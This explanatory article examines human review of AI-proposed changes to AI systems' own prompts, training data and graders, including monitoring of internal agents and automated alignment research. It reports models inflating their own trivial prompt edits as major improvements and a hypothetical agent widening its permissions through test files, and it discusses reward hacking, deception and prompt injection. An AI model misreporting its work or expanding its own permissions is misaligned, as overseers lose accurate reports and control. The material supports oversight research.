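# Human evaluation of AI-proposed changes to an AI system's own training or instructions

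## What an AI system can change about itself, and who decides

AI systems now draft changes to the instructions, training data and software that shape AI systems, sometimes including themselves. In human evaluation, a person examines a proposed change, judges whether it would make the system better, worse or just different, and accepts or rejects it. The proposer is the AI system that suggests or makes the change, and the reviewer is the person who decides on it, with or without AI help.

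### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and code. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge and can continue any text, but it isn't yet an assistant. If given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

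Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant with particular behaviour. In some of it, the model learns to imitate good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The score is called the reward signal, and the grader can be a program, a person or another AI model. The choice of grader matters a lot because the training program uses only the score, not what the developers intended.

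For some tasks the grader can be nearly perfect. A task is checkable if running a test or checking a proof settles the result. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses one as a standing measure, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described in June 2026. Each new model gets some code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The size of the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code had, so the comparison between models is the informative part.)

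Honesty and caution have no such check, and experts may disagree about what counts as a good result on fuzzy tasks like these. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, such as a benchmark score for honesty. Training hard against a proxy can raise the score without making the system more honest. One partial defence is a held-out test, which the proposer never saw or optimised against.

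A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but changes to other parts of the system can still alter its behaviour a good deal. The system prompt is the set of written instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. Memory files hold notes that the system saves in one session and reads in later ones. Skill files hold instructions that the system loads for particular jobs. Ordinary software around the model passes text to it, carries out its commands, enforces its permissions and keeps the logs. Users can't easily tell which of these parts produced a given answer, but reviewers must, because the parts differ in how visible a change is and how completely a bad one can be undone.

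| What the proposer changes | What the reviewer gets to see | How easily the change comes undone |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the system prompt | Old and new wording, in plain language | Easily: restore the old line |
| Memory and skill files | Readable text, but often many files that grow between reviews | Easily, if earlier versions exist |
| Surrounding software: tools, permissions, logs | Code differences and test results | Usually easily, except for missing logs and actions already taken |
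| Training data | Samples from a set too large to read, and the code that made it | Retrain, or go back to an earlier copy of the model |
| The grader | Its code or written instructions, and a sample of its scores | Retrain every model that learned from those scores |
| The training method | Code, a rationale, and scores from trial runs | Retrain, at a cost that grows with the model |
| The weights themselves | Numbers that nobody can read as text, and behaviour before and after | Easily with a saved copy, hardly at all once others have downloaded the new one |

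The middle column gets worse fairly steadily from top to bottom. A reviewer can read a prompt edit and argue with it, whereas a change to the grader acts through thousands or millions of scores, and what the model learned from them shows up only in how it behaves afterwards. The right-hand column is less regular. Swapping one file of weights for an older one is technically simple, but if the changed model has meanwhile written code, notes or training data that later models use, the swap leaves all of that in place.

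### What "its own" can mean

People speak loosely of AI improving "itself", and the phrase covers three situations.

When an agent rewrites its own memory file, the model stays the same but behaves differently from the next session on. A reviewer can run the system with and without the edit and compare the results.

A proposer can also work on a sibling, another model of roughly the same generation, as often happens in safety research. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude designed and ran every experiment on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method did well on the models in the experiment but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The weakness of evidence from siblings is that a reviewer who wants to apply a result elsewhere has to judge whether it will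 transfer, as well as the result itself.

An AI system can also affect the next model, which may train on data the current model generated, using code it wrote. Trial runs on smaller models help, but the full effect of a training change appears only after the developer has paid for the training. Errors can also accumulate from one model to the next. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent while people understand it less.

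### From proposal to release

Take a small invented case. A coding agent has to ask a person before it runs any command, and it asks dozens of times a day. It proposes one new line for its own system prompt, allowing it to run the project's tests without asking. Its claim is that this saves time and costs nothing in quality. A careful review then goes through five steps:

1. Proposal: the agent submits the new line, with its reason and the benefit it expects.
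2. Inspection: the reviewer reads the wording and thinks about what the system might do under it, including in cases the agent did not mention.
3. Test: someone runs the system with and without the line on the same tasks, preferably including held-out ones.
4. Decision: the reviewer accepts the change, rejects it or sends it back.
5. Release: the change goes live, perhaps for a few users first, and people watch for effects that the test missed.

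A change to training goes through the same steps, but the middle ones take more resources, and step 3 may take days of computing time. Real reviews also rarely follow the steps this neatly. AI systems already do part of the inspection. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When Anthropic went back over the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have flagged about one in three of them. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but neither the engineers nor the AI reviewer would have stopped the other two thirds or so.

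### How much of AI development AI systems now do

AI systems already help change themselves at the companies that build the strongest models. The Chinese developer MiniMax has a self-improvement pipeline, and Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says that figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

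In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. According to Globaia, a site that charts data on AI, Anthropic produced the first measure by dividing the making of its models into 378 kinds of task. It rated each one monthly on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). In March 2026, Claude led 1% of the work. By August it led 26%, and AI either collaborated or led on more than 90%. No part of the work reached full automation.

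"Led" here means that Claude took a high-level request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. So about a quarter of the work of building Claude already consists of an AI proposing something and a human deciding whether to accept it. The ratings come largely from Claude, which is a reason for some caution, although they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so the scale is imprecise whoever applies it.

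Epoch AI has also divided the work of frontier labs into 62 tasks. According to Globaia's summary, Epoch judges that AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching training runs and reviewing code. People still choose what to work on, decide what ships and allocate computing power, and AI only helps them think through these decisions. Epoch calls these judgments best guesses meant to start a discussion.

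It is less clear how long people will keep their lead in judgement. Anthropic chose 129 moments at which one of its researchers had steered a session in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this but cannot yet replace a researcher who is choosing well.

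Human approvers have limited time. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal research platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. According to Globaia, an automated monitor screens every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total, and people look at each blocked action within a week. A second monitor reads everything afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half of their working week. People at the company clearly do not read most of what its agents produce, and Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck.

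Almost all of these numbers come from the company they describe. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AI companies give it access to their models but do not pay it. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report the main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

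The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

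If the doubling is real, the people doing the research must be moving much faster than twice their old speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute, and the two growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To get from two units to four while compute grows as before, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally,

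progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute),

and with experiment compute held fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, which gives 4 to 9 times. Since the easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps 10, and calls it very uncertain.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a labour gain of about 12 times, but such self-reports tend to run high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents put the gain in their speed at a median of 3 times and the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures. A labour gain anywhere near 10 times can only hold if people also check work about ten times faster or do less checking.

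Who decides is also unsettled at the level of the whole company. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which roughly means progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company has told investors that it may imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

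### The two questions a reviewer faces

A reviewer has to ask whether a change does what the proposal claims and what else it does, regardless of which part of the system it alters or who proposed it.

Suppose a coding agent proposes that it be allowed to run tests without asking. A week of logs would go a long way towards showing whether the change works as intended, with fewer interruptions and no drop in the quality of the work. Side effects are harder to evaluate because nobody supplies a list of them to check. In this case, the agent can write tests, and tests are code, so permission to run them unasked is close to permission to run anything the agent first puts in a test file. Measuring the time saved would not reveal this, but a reviewer might notice it by reading the one line of English that grants the permission and thinking for a minute. A new grader or a new batch of training data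 has no such line to read, and its possible side effects include anything the model might learn from it.

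## Reviewing an AI's edits to its own written instructions

Edits to a system prompt should be among the easiest changes to review. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts across 54 runs without human approval.

### Models reviewing themselves

Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model read its current prompt, drafted a new version and held test conversations with a copy of itself running on the draft. It wrote up its findings, then committed the draft as the next version, discarded it, or declared that no further change would help. After a commit, the loop began again. A run ended at version 20 if the model hadn't stopped by then, although Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101 to see whether it would stop, and it didn't. The model therefore both proposed and reviewed the changes, and chose its own test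 questions.

Each model did the task three times under each of three framings. Under "freedom", the instructions set no goal. Under "happiness", the model had to make itself happier, whatever it took that to mean. Under "improvement", it had to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. All three framings included a statement that stopping was acceptable.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per version |
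|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 63 of 88 (72%) | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 58 of 85 (68%) | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 25 of 138 (18%) | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 23 of 146 (16%) | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 124 of 283 (44%) | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 9 of 252 (4%) | 2.8 |

The choice of model made more difference than the framing, but the framing mattered too. Models stopped in 15 of 18 freedom runs, 9 of 18 happiness runs and 7 of 18 improvement runs. Six of those seven were Claude runs, so the other four models stopped once in 12 attempts. Grok-4 stopped in every freedom and happiness run but in none of the improvement runs. The low improvement count is awkward because that framing, "make yourself better", is the closest of the three to what a company would ask for.

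GPT-4o accepted 96% of its own drafts, which suggests that it had no standard for rejecting them. Gemini-3 Pro rejected almost half of its drafts but still rarely stopped, so rejecting drafts isn't enough to show good judgement. Stopping doesn't prove good judgement either. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped because tests it had written itself found no clear failures.

### An edit and the reason given for it

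In the long GPT-4o run, the change from version 49 to version 50 came with a note calling it a "remarkable evolution" in "empathy, cultural insight, and ethical innovation". The prompt kept the same eight sections, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded", "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

Grok-4 did something similar on a smaller scale. At version 18 of one run, it added the words "health literacy" to one bullet point and called this "a genuine step forward in making Grok a more health-conscious assistant". It backed the claim with a report on several test conversations, covering matters such as safety, empathy and bias.

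Anyone reading only these notes would conclude that both systems were improving quickly. Comparing the old and new wording takes a few seconds and corrects that impression, so reviewers do better to read the edit before the reason given for it. The comparison shows that the reason is inflated, but it doesn't show whether the edit changes the model's behavior, which even two added words can do.

Reading a prompt for its values has a similar weakness. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and a search of the 134 freedom prompts found no words related to deception, domination or power-seeking. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns what the models wrote, not how they behave. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, each one's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models'. The models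 seem largely to have restated values they had already acquired in post-training.

Deletions can look more significant than they are. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Most reviewers would want an explanation for such a large cut. Yet when Sonnet tested the prompt on about 15 scenarios, it found nothing lost compared with an earlier 50-word version, which is plausible if training was already producing most of the behaviour.

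### A blind comparison of old and new

Stroganov ran a blind audit of the improvement runs to find out whether the edits changed anything. For each sampled edit, the audit took a question the model had used in its own testing and generated two new answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. A judge saw them as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" and picked the better one. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if it favoured the same answer both times. The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro because its provider no longer offered it.

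| Model | New version better | Old version better | Verdict flipped with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov labels the last column "indistinguishable". To see what 20 flips out of 20 means, suppose that a judge ignores the answers and picks whichever comes first with probability *p*. It agrees with itself only if it picks the first position in one round and the second position in the other, so

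P(agreement) = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

A judge that tosses a coin has a *p* of 1/2 and a 1/2 chance of agreement. Over 20 comparisons, it would produce about 5 wins for the new version, 5 for the old and 10 flips. Its chance of 20 flips would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore followed position rather than chance, and did so very consistently. Even a judge that chose the same position 90% of the time would flip on all 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

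That leaves two explanations. Either the old and new answers were practically the same, or GPT-4o was too poor a judge to detect a difference. Model judges commonly favour a position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four recent judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose, and the eight in *LLMAdBench* (2026) were inconsistent under swapping 31% of the time on average. A rate of 100% is far higher. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, which favours the first explanation. But GPT-4o's smaller relative, GPT-4o-mini, has a strong position bias too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 273 of its 300 verdicts that plainly followed position went to the answer shown second. Having a person or a stronger model read the same 20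 pairs could show which explanation is right.

A graded scale would also have helped. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a method in which the judge scores each pair from +2 (the answer in slot A is much better) to −2 (the answer in slot B is much better). If *q* is the judge's preference for one candidate's answer and *b* is its preference for slot A, the score is *q* + *b* when that answer is in slot A and −*q* + *b* when it is in slot B. Half the difference between the two scores gives *q*, and half their sum gives *b*. A judge that answers +2 and then +1 after the swap has picked slot A both times, so Stroganov's rule would record a flip, but the scores show a small preference for the answer that started in slot A (*q* = 0.5) and a large one for the slot itself (*b* = 1.5). The arithmetic assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it can give wrong results near the ends.

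The other rows also call for caution. Grok-4's 4 wins, 4 losses and 12 ties are close to what chance would produce. GPT-5.1's edits look harmful, but chance alone would split 11 decided comparisons at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. Its prompts did grow from about 800 words to 2,400, while the judge kept preferring the shorter, more concrete answers written under the older version.

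Claude Opus 4.5 has the best record, although five of its seven wins came from its first edit, where the alternative was no system prompt. Across all five models, the first self-written prompt beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5. In the other 60 comparisons, where a model revised a prompt it had already written, the new version won 9 times, the old version won 11 times, and the verdict flipped 40 times. These results give little evidence that any of the models could reliably improve on its own earlier draft.

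Each model judged its own answers, once with its old prompt and once with no self-written prompt. The audit therefore measures whether a model can recognise an improvement in its own answers, not whether a user or an expert would see one. All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the individual scores are weak evidence about today's systems.

### Separating an effect from noise

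A language model usually answers the same question differently each time, so a difference in results between two versions may be due to chance. Stroganov searched 631 notes, reasons and stopping declarations from the improvement runs and found none in which a model mentioned this possibility about its own tests. No model repeated a test to check for it.

An edit that does nothing useful can still get the best score in a test. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six automated methods that generate about 100 candidate prompts and keep the one that scores best on just 20 questions. In 72 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the winning prompts did worse than the unedited baseline on 100 held-out questions. If a system passes three quarters of pass-or-fail questions, chance moves its score by a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on 20 questions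 and 4 points on 100. With 100 candidates, the top scorer is quite likely to have won by luck.

Only one task benefited from all six methods, with gains of up to 6.8 points, because it needed a structured output format that the model could produce but didn't use by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts and leaving the existing prompt alone if the best candidate gains less than 2 points on held-out questions.

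A support chatbot at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre, has a more careful procedure. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, describe the system around it, which reads the chatbot's logs and works out why an answer failed, for example because the documentation was missing or a prompt was bad. Unlike in Stroganov's runs, people write the edits to this diagnostic system's rules and prompts, and people decide on them. Each edit goes through four steps:

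1. A reviewer finds a recurring error.
2. The reviewer proposes one limited change and names in advance the target cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same.
3. The system runs with the change.
4. The change goes in only if the targets improve and the controls remain stable.

Experts had labelled 150 past exchanges with the right diagnosis, and 52 of these were hidden from whoever designed the edits. Reviewers accepted three of the 12 edits and rejected the rest. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 exchanges, and from 35 to 40 of the hidden 52. The second gain is small enough that much of it could be due to chance. Only one expert had labelled about two thirds of the 150 exchanges.

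Jiang and colleagues also tested an edit that did not change the meaning of the instructions. It still changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one trial and 11 in another, with only two changing both times. The first edit they accepted also changed nine diagnoses, so counting changed outputs could not have distinguished the two edits. But all nine of its changes were corrections, and it made no other labelled case worse.

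Rerunning the old version also helped in a test of a new prompt for the chatbot itself, which had been asking users too many clarifying questions. With the old prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 asked a clarifying question in response to 145 of 288 user questions. A second run of the old prompt gave 128, and the new prompt gave 101. The edit seems to have removed 44 clarifying questions compared with the first run, but 17 of those went away without any edit, so the fair figure is 27.

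Cases where the assistant should have asked a question but didn't also rose, from 4 to 9, and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6. Answers to the control questions changed too, so the test can't separate the effect of the new instruction from the effect of rewording the prompt. A placebo prompt, reworded but with no new instruction, would separate them. Neither version has replaced the one in use. Someone still has to judge how many missed questions are acceptable for each interruption avoided.

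### A language model as the outside check

Expert labels and repeated runs take time, and some systems revise themselves at every step of training. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as the outside reviewer for systems that invent their own coding and reasoning tasks, attempt them and train on the results. The reviewer comments on the task, the plan, the reasoning, the output and the result of running that output. It may point out problems but not supply fixes. A language model then merges a summary of the comments into the system prompt for the next step, so both the written instructions and the weights change during training.

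The control was the same training with a fixed safety prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter version of one system, supervision lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 11.2% to 7.9%. It also raised resistance to reward hacking, meaning refusal to pursue a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, from 43.9% to 73.2%. The reported resistance scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test had 41 items and that the gain was from 18 items to 30. Supervision beat the fixed prompt in 25 of 30 comparisons across six models, but many of the margins were small, and it lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's mathematics score by 2 points.

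Feedback on execution results contributed more to these gains than comments on plans or reasoning. When Shi and colleagues removed the comments on plans, the average score fell by 3.1%. Removing the comments on reasoning lowered it by 6.2%, and removing the feedback on execution results lowered it by 14.3%. A supervising model is therefore useful mostly when it has a test result to work from. The experiment shows that another model can steer this process on the chosen measures, but because no person approved the successive prompts, it doesn't show whether a human reader would have accepted them.

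### What reading can settle

A reader can see from the text alone that an edit is cosmetic, contradicts another line, or gives the system a new permission. Under the happiness framing, GPT-5.1's prompts grew to between about 900 and 2,800 words of gentle encouragement, and one of them included "You are allowed to stop there without second-guessing." In a coding agent, that line could lead the agent to check its work less. An attentive reviewer would question it, but a reviewer's attention may lapse in a prompt that long.

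Reading the instructions might also have prevented a public failure. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist statements on the social network X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the company blamed an outdated instruction included in the system prompt by mistake. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and Grok mirrored the tone of the posts around it. A reviewer could have guessed from the wording roughly what kind of posts might follow, though not their exact content.

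The wording of many edits gives no such hint. In April 2026, engineers at Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to make it less wordy. The line limited the text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After users complained about quality, the company ran broader tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line four days after release.

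People wrote that line, and it looks entirely sensible. If the loss was 3 points on a pass-or-fail test that the system passes three quarters of the time, detecting it at two standard errors would take roughly 1,700 independent questions per version. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces that number. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to this system prompt, separately for each model.

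The kind of instruction a line contains doesn't predict its effect very well either. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 successive prompt revisions. Adding instructions to monitor one's own reasoning was associated with a gain of 6.2 points on tasks that require following a sequence of steps, but a loss of 1.9 points on commonsense questions. The evidence is observational, and only the gain remained statistically significant after correction for the 60 comparisons.

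Test results also go out of date, so an edit that passed on an older model needs testing again on a newer one. Zhang and colleagues found that on the task where all six methods had helped Claude Haiku, only one helped Amazon's Nova Lite. According to the developer Willison's notes on how the Claude Code team works, examples in the system prompt are no longer good practice for the newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, lists of prohibitions can make results worse, and the team recently cut the Claude Code prompt by 80%.

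Reading the edit still helps a reviewer choose the tests. Anthropic's first round also compared results before and after the change, but it missed the drop because the set didn't include the right test. A reviewer who sees a 100-word cap can think of tasks that need longer answers, such as explaining a complicated bug, and add some to the tests before the instruction goes live.

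## Testing AI-designed training changes against a score

A training change rarely contains anything as easy to question as a 100-word cap. One response is to train a model with the change and look at its score instead of trying to predict the effect.

In two Anthropic studies from 2026, AI agents worked this way for days at a time. These agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), propose, run and refine experiments on making AI models safer. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.) One of the studies is the April project in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

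### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems come to outperform the people who supervise them, the supervisors' feedback will often be wrong. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitated this situation in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with two existing Qwen models. A model with 0.5 billion parameters acted as the supervisor, and one with 4 billion acted as the system it supervised. The task was to read two chat responses and pick the better one.

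1. The small model learns the task from correctly labelled examples and becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. The large model, the student, trains on the new examples with only the teacher's labels to go on.
4. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which sets the ceiling.
5. All three models answer the same held-out questions.

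The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Because the gap between teacher and ceiling is only 20 points, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05.

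Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace, shared findings with the others on a forum, and sent its predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR.

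The comparison favours the agents somewhat. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours in total, and they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit without limit. The agents also had some human help, since each was given a different, deliberately vague research direction to start from. Without those directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

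Some of the methods are easy to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.68, first trains the student only on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident. It then trains on the full set at half the learning rate, so that the noisier labels don't undo what the student has learned. Other methods have many more parts. One that reached 0.93 trains 16 copies of the student, searches each copy's internal activity for a signal of which answer is true, and combines their predictions.

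### Whether the gain carries over

The agents could submit without limit, so Wen and colleagues say the chat test in effect became part of the search. For a cleaner check, they tested two of the methods on new tasks, which involved judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to retune settings but not to change the methods.

The method that scored 0.97 on chat scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths and reduced performance on code. This second method relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which are much weaker for code than for maths. Someone who understood the method might have predicted this failure, but the chat score did not indicate it.

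The team had less success when it adapted one method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which chat responses people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

According to the technical account, the method tried in production had a PGR of 0.78, so it was not the one that scored 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the best method failed in production. The method that was tried asks the untrained strong model to choose between the two responses under several wordings, uses the answers to estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong, and corrects those labels. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues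 suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too crude, since they only tried a forced choice between A and B. The trial is therefore evidence that a high score on small models may not carry over to production, but it doesn't test the 0.97 method.

### Ten failures and a combined score

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is closer to ordinary safety work. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure. For each one, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve and assigned five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to train the behaviour out of it.

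| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Methods tried | Gap closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
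| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
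| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The last column combines three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the closed fraction is the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that the training covers:

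closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *k*th root of the product of all *k* fractions. This stops an agent from winning by perfecting the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.8 on another and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is 0 because one of the factors is 0. A method that closes 0.5 of the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 0.5.

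Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before training.

The best method for reducing deception is one example of these changes. When asked plainly, the model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may go along with a falsehood if the user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear or plants a false statement for the model to continue. The method collects the model's plain answers and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. That could easily teach it to contradict or ignore whatever a user adds, so the agent built pairs of examples that were identical except that the planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The best human idea for reducing deception took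 the same basic approach.

### Tests that the agents never saw

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour on different material. For prompt injection, the agents worked on text tasks, while the held-out test had the model use tools. Some held-out tests were more similar to the agents' own benchmarks. The power-seeking test used new games from a benchmark on which the agents were already trying to raise the score, and the privacy test used a different part of the same benchmark the agents used for privacy.

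On all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then picked the method with the best held-out score among the leaders and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains held.

They kept one more test, Petri, out of all this selection. Petri is an open-source auditing tool in which an AI model plays the user, invents a scenario that might bring out the bad behaviour, and talks with the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both the user and the judge. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

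This is decent evidence that the training changed general behaviour, not just benchmark scores. But a single held-out test can mislead, as a side experiment on prompt injection showed. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for one benchmark instead of the usual set. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one, so a reviewer who saw only those two results would have passed it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

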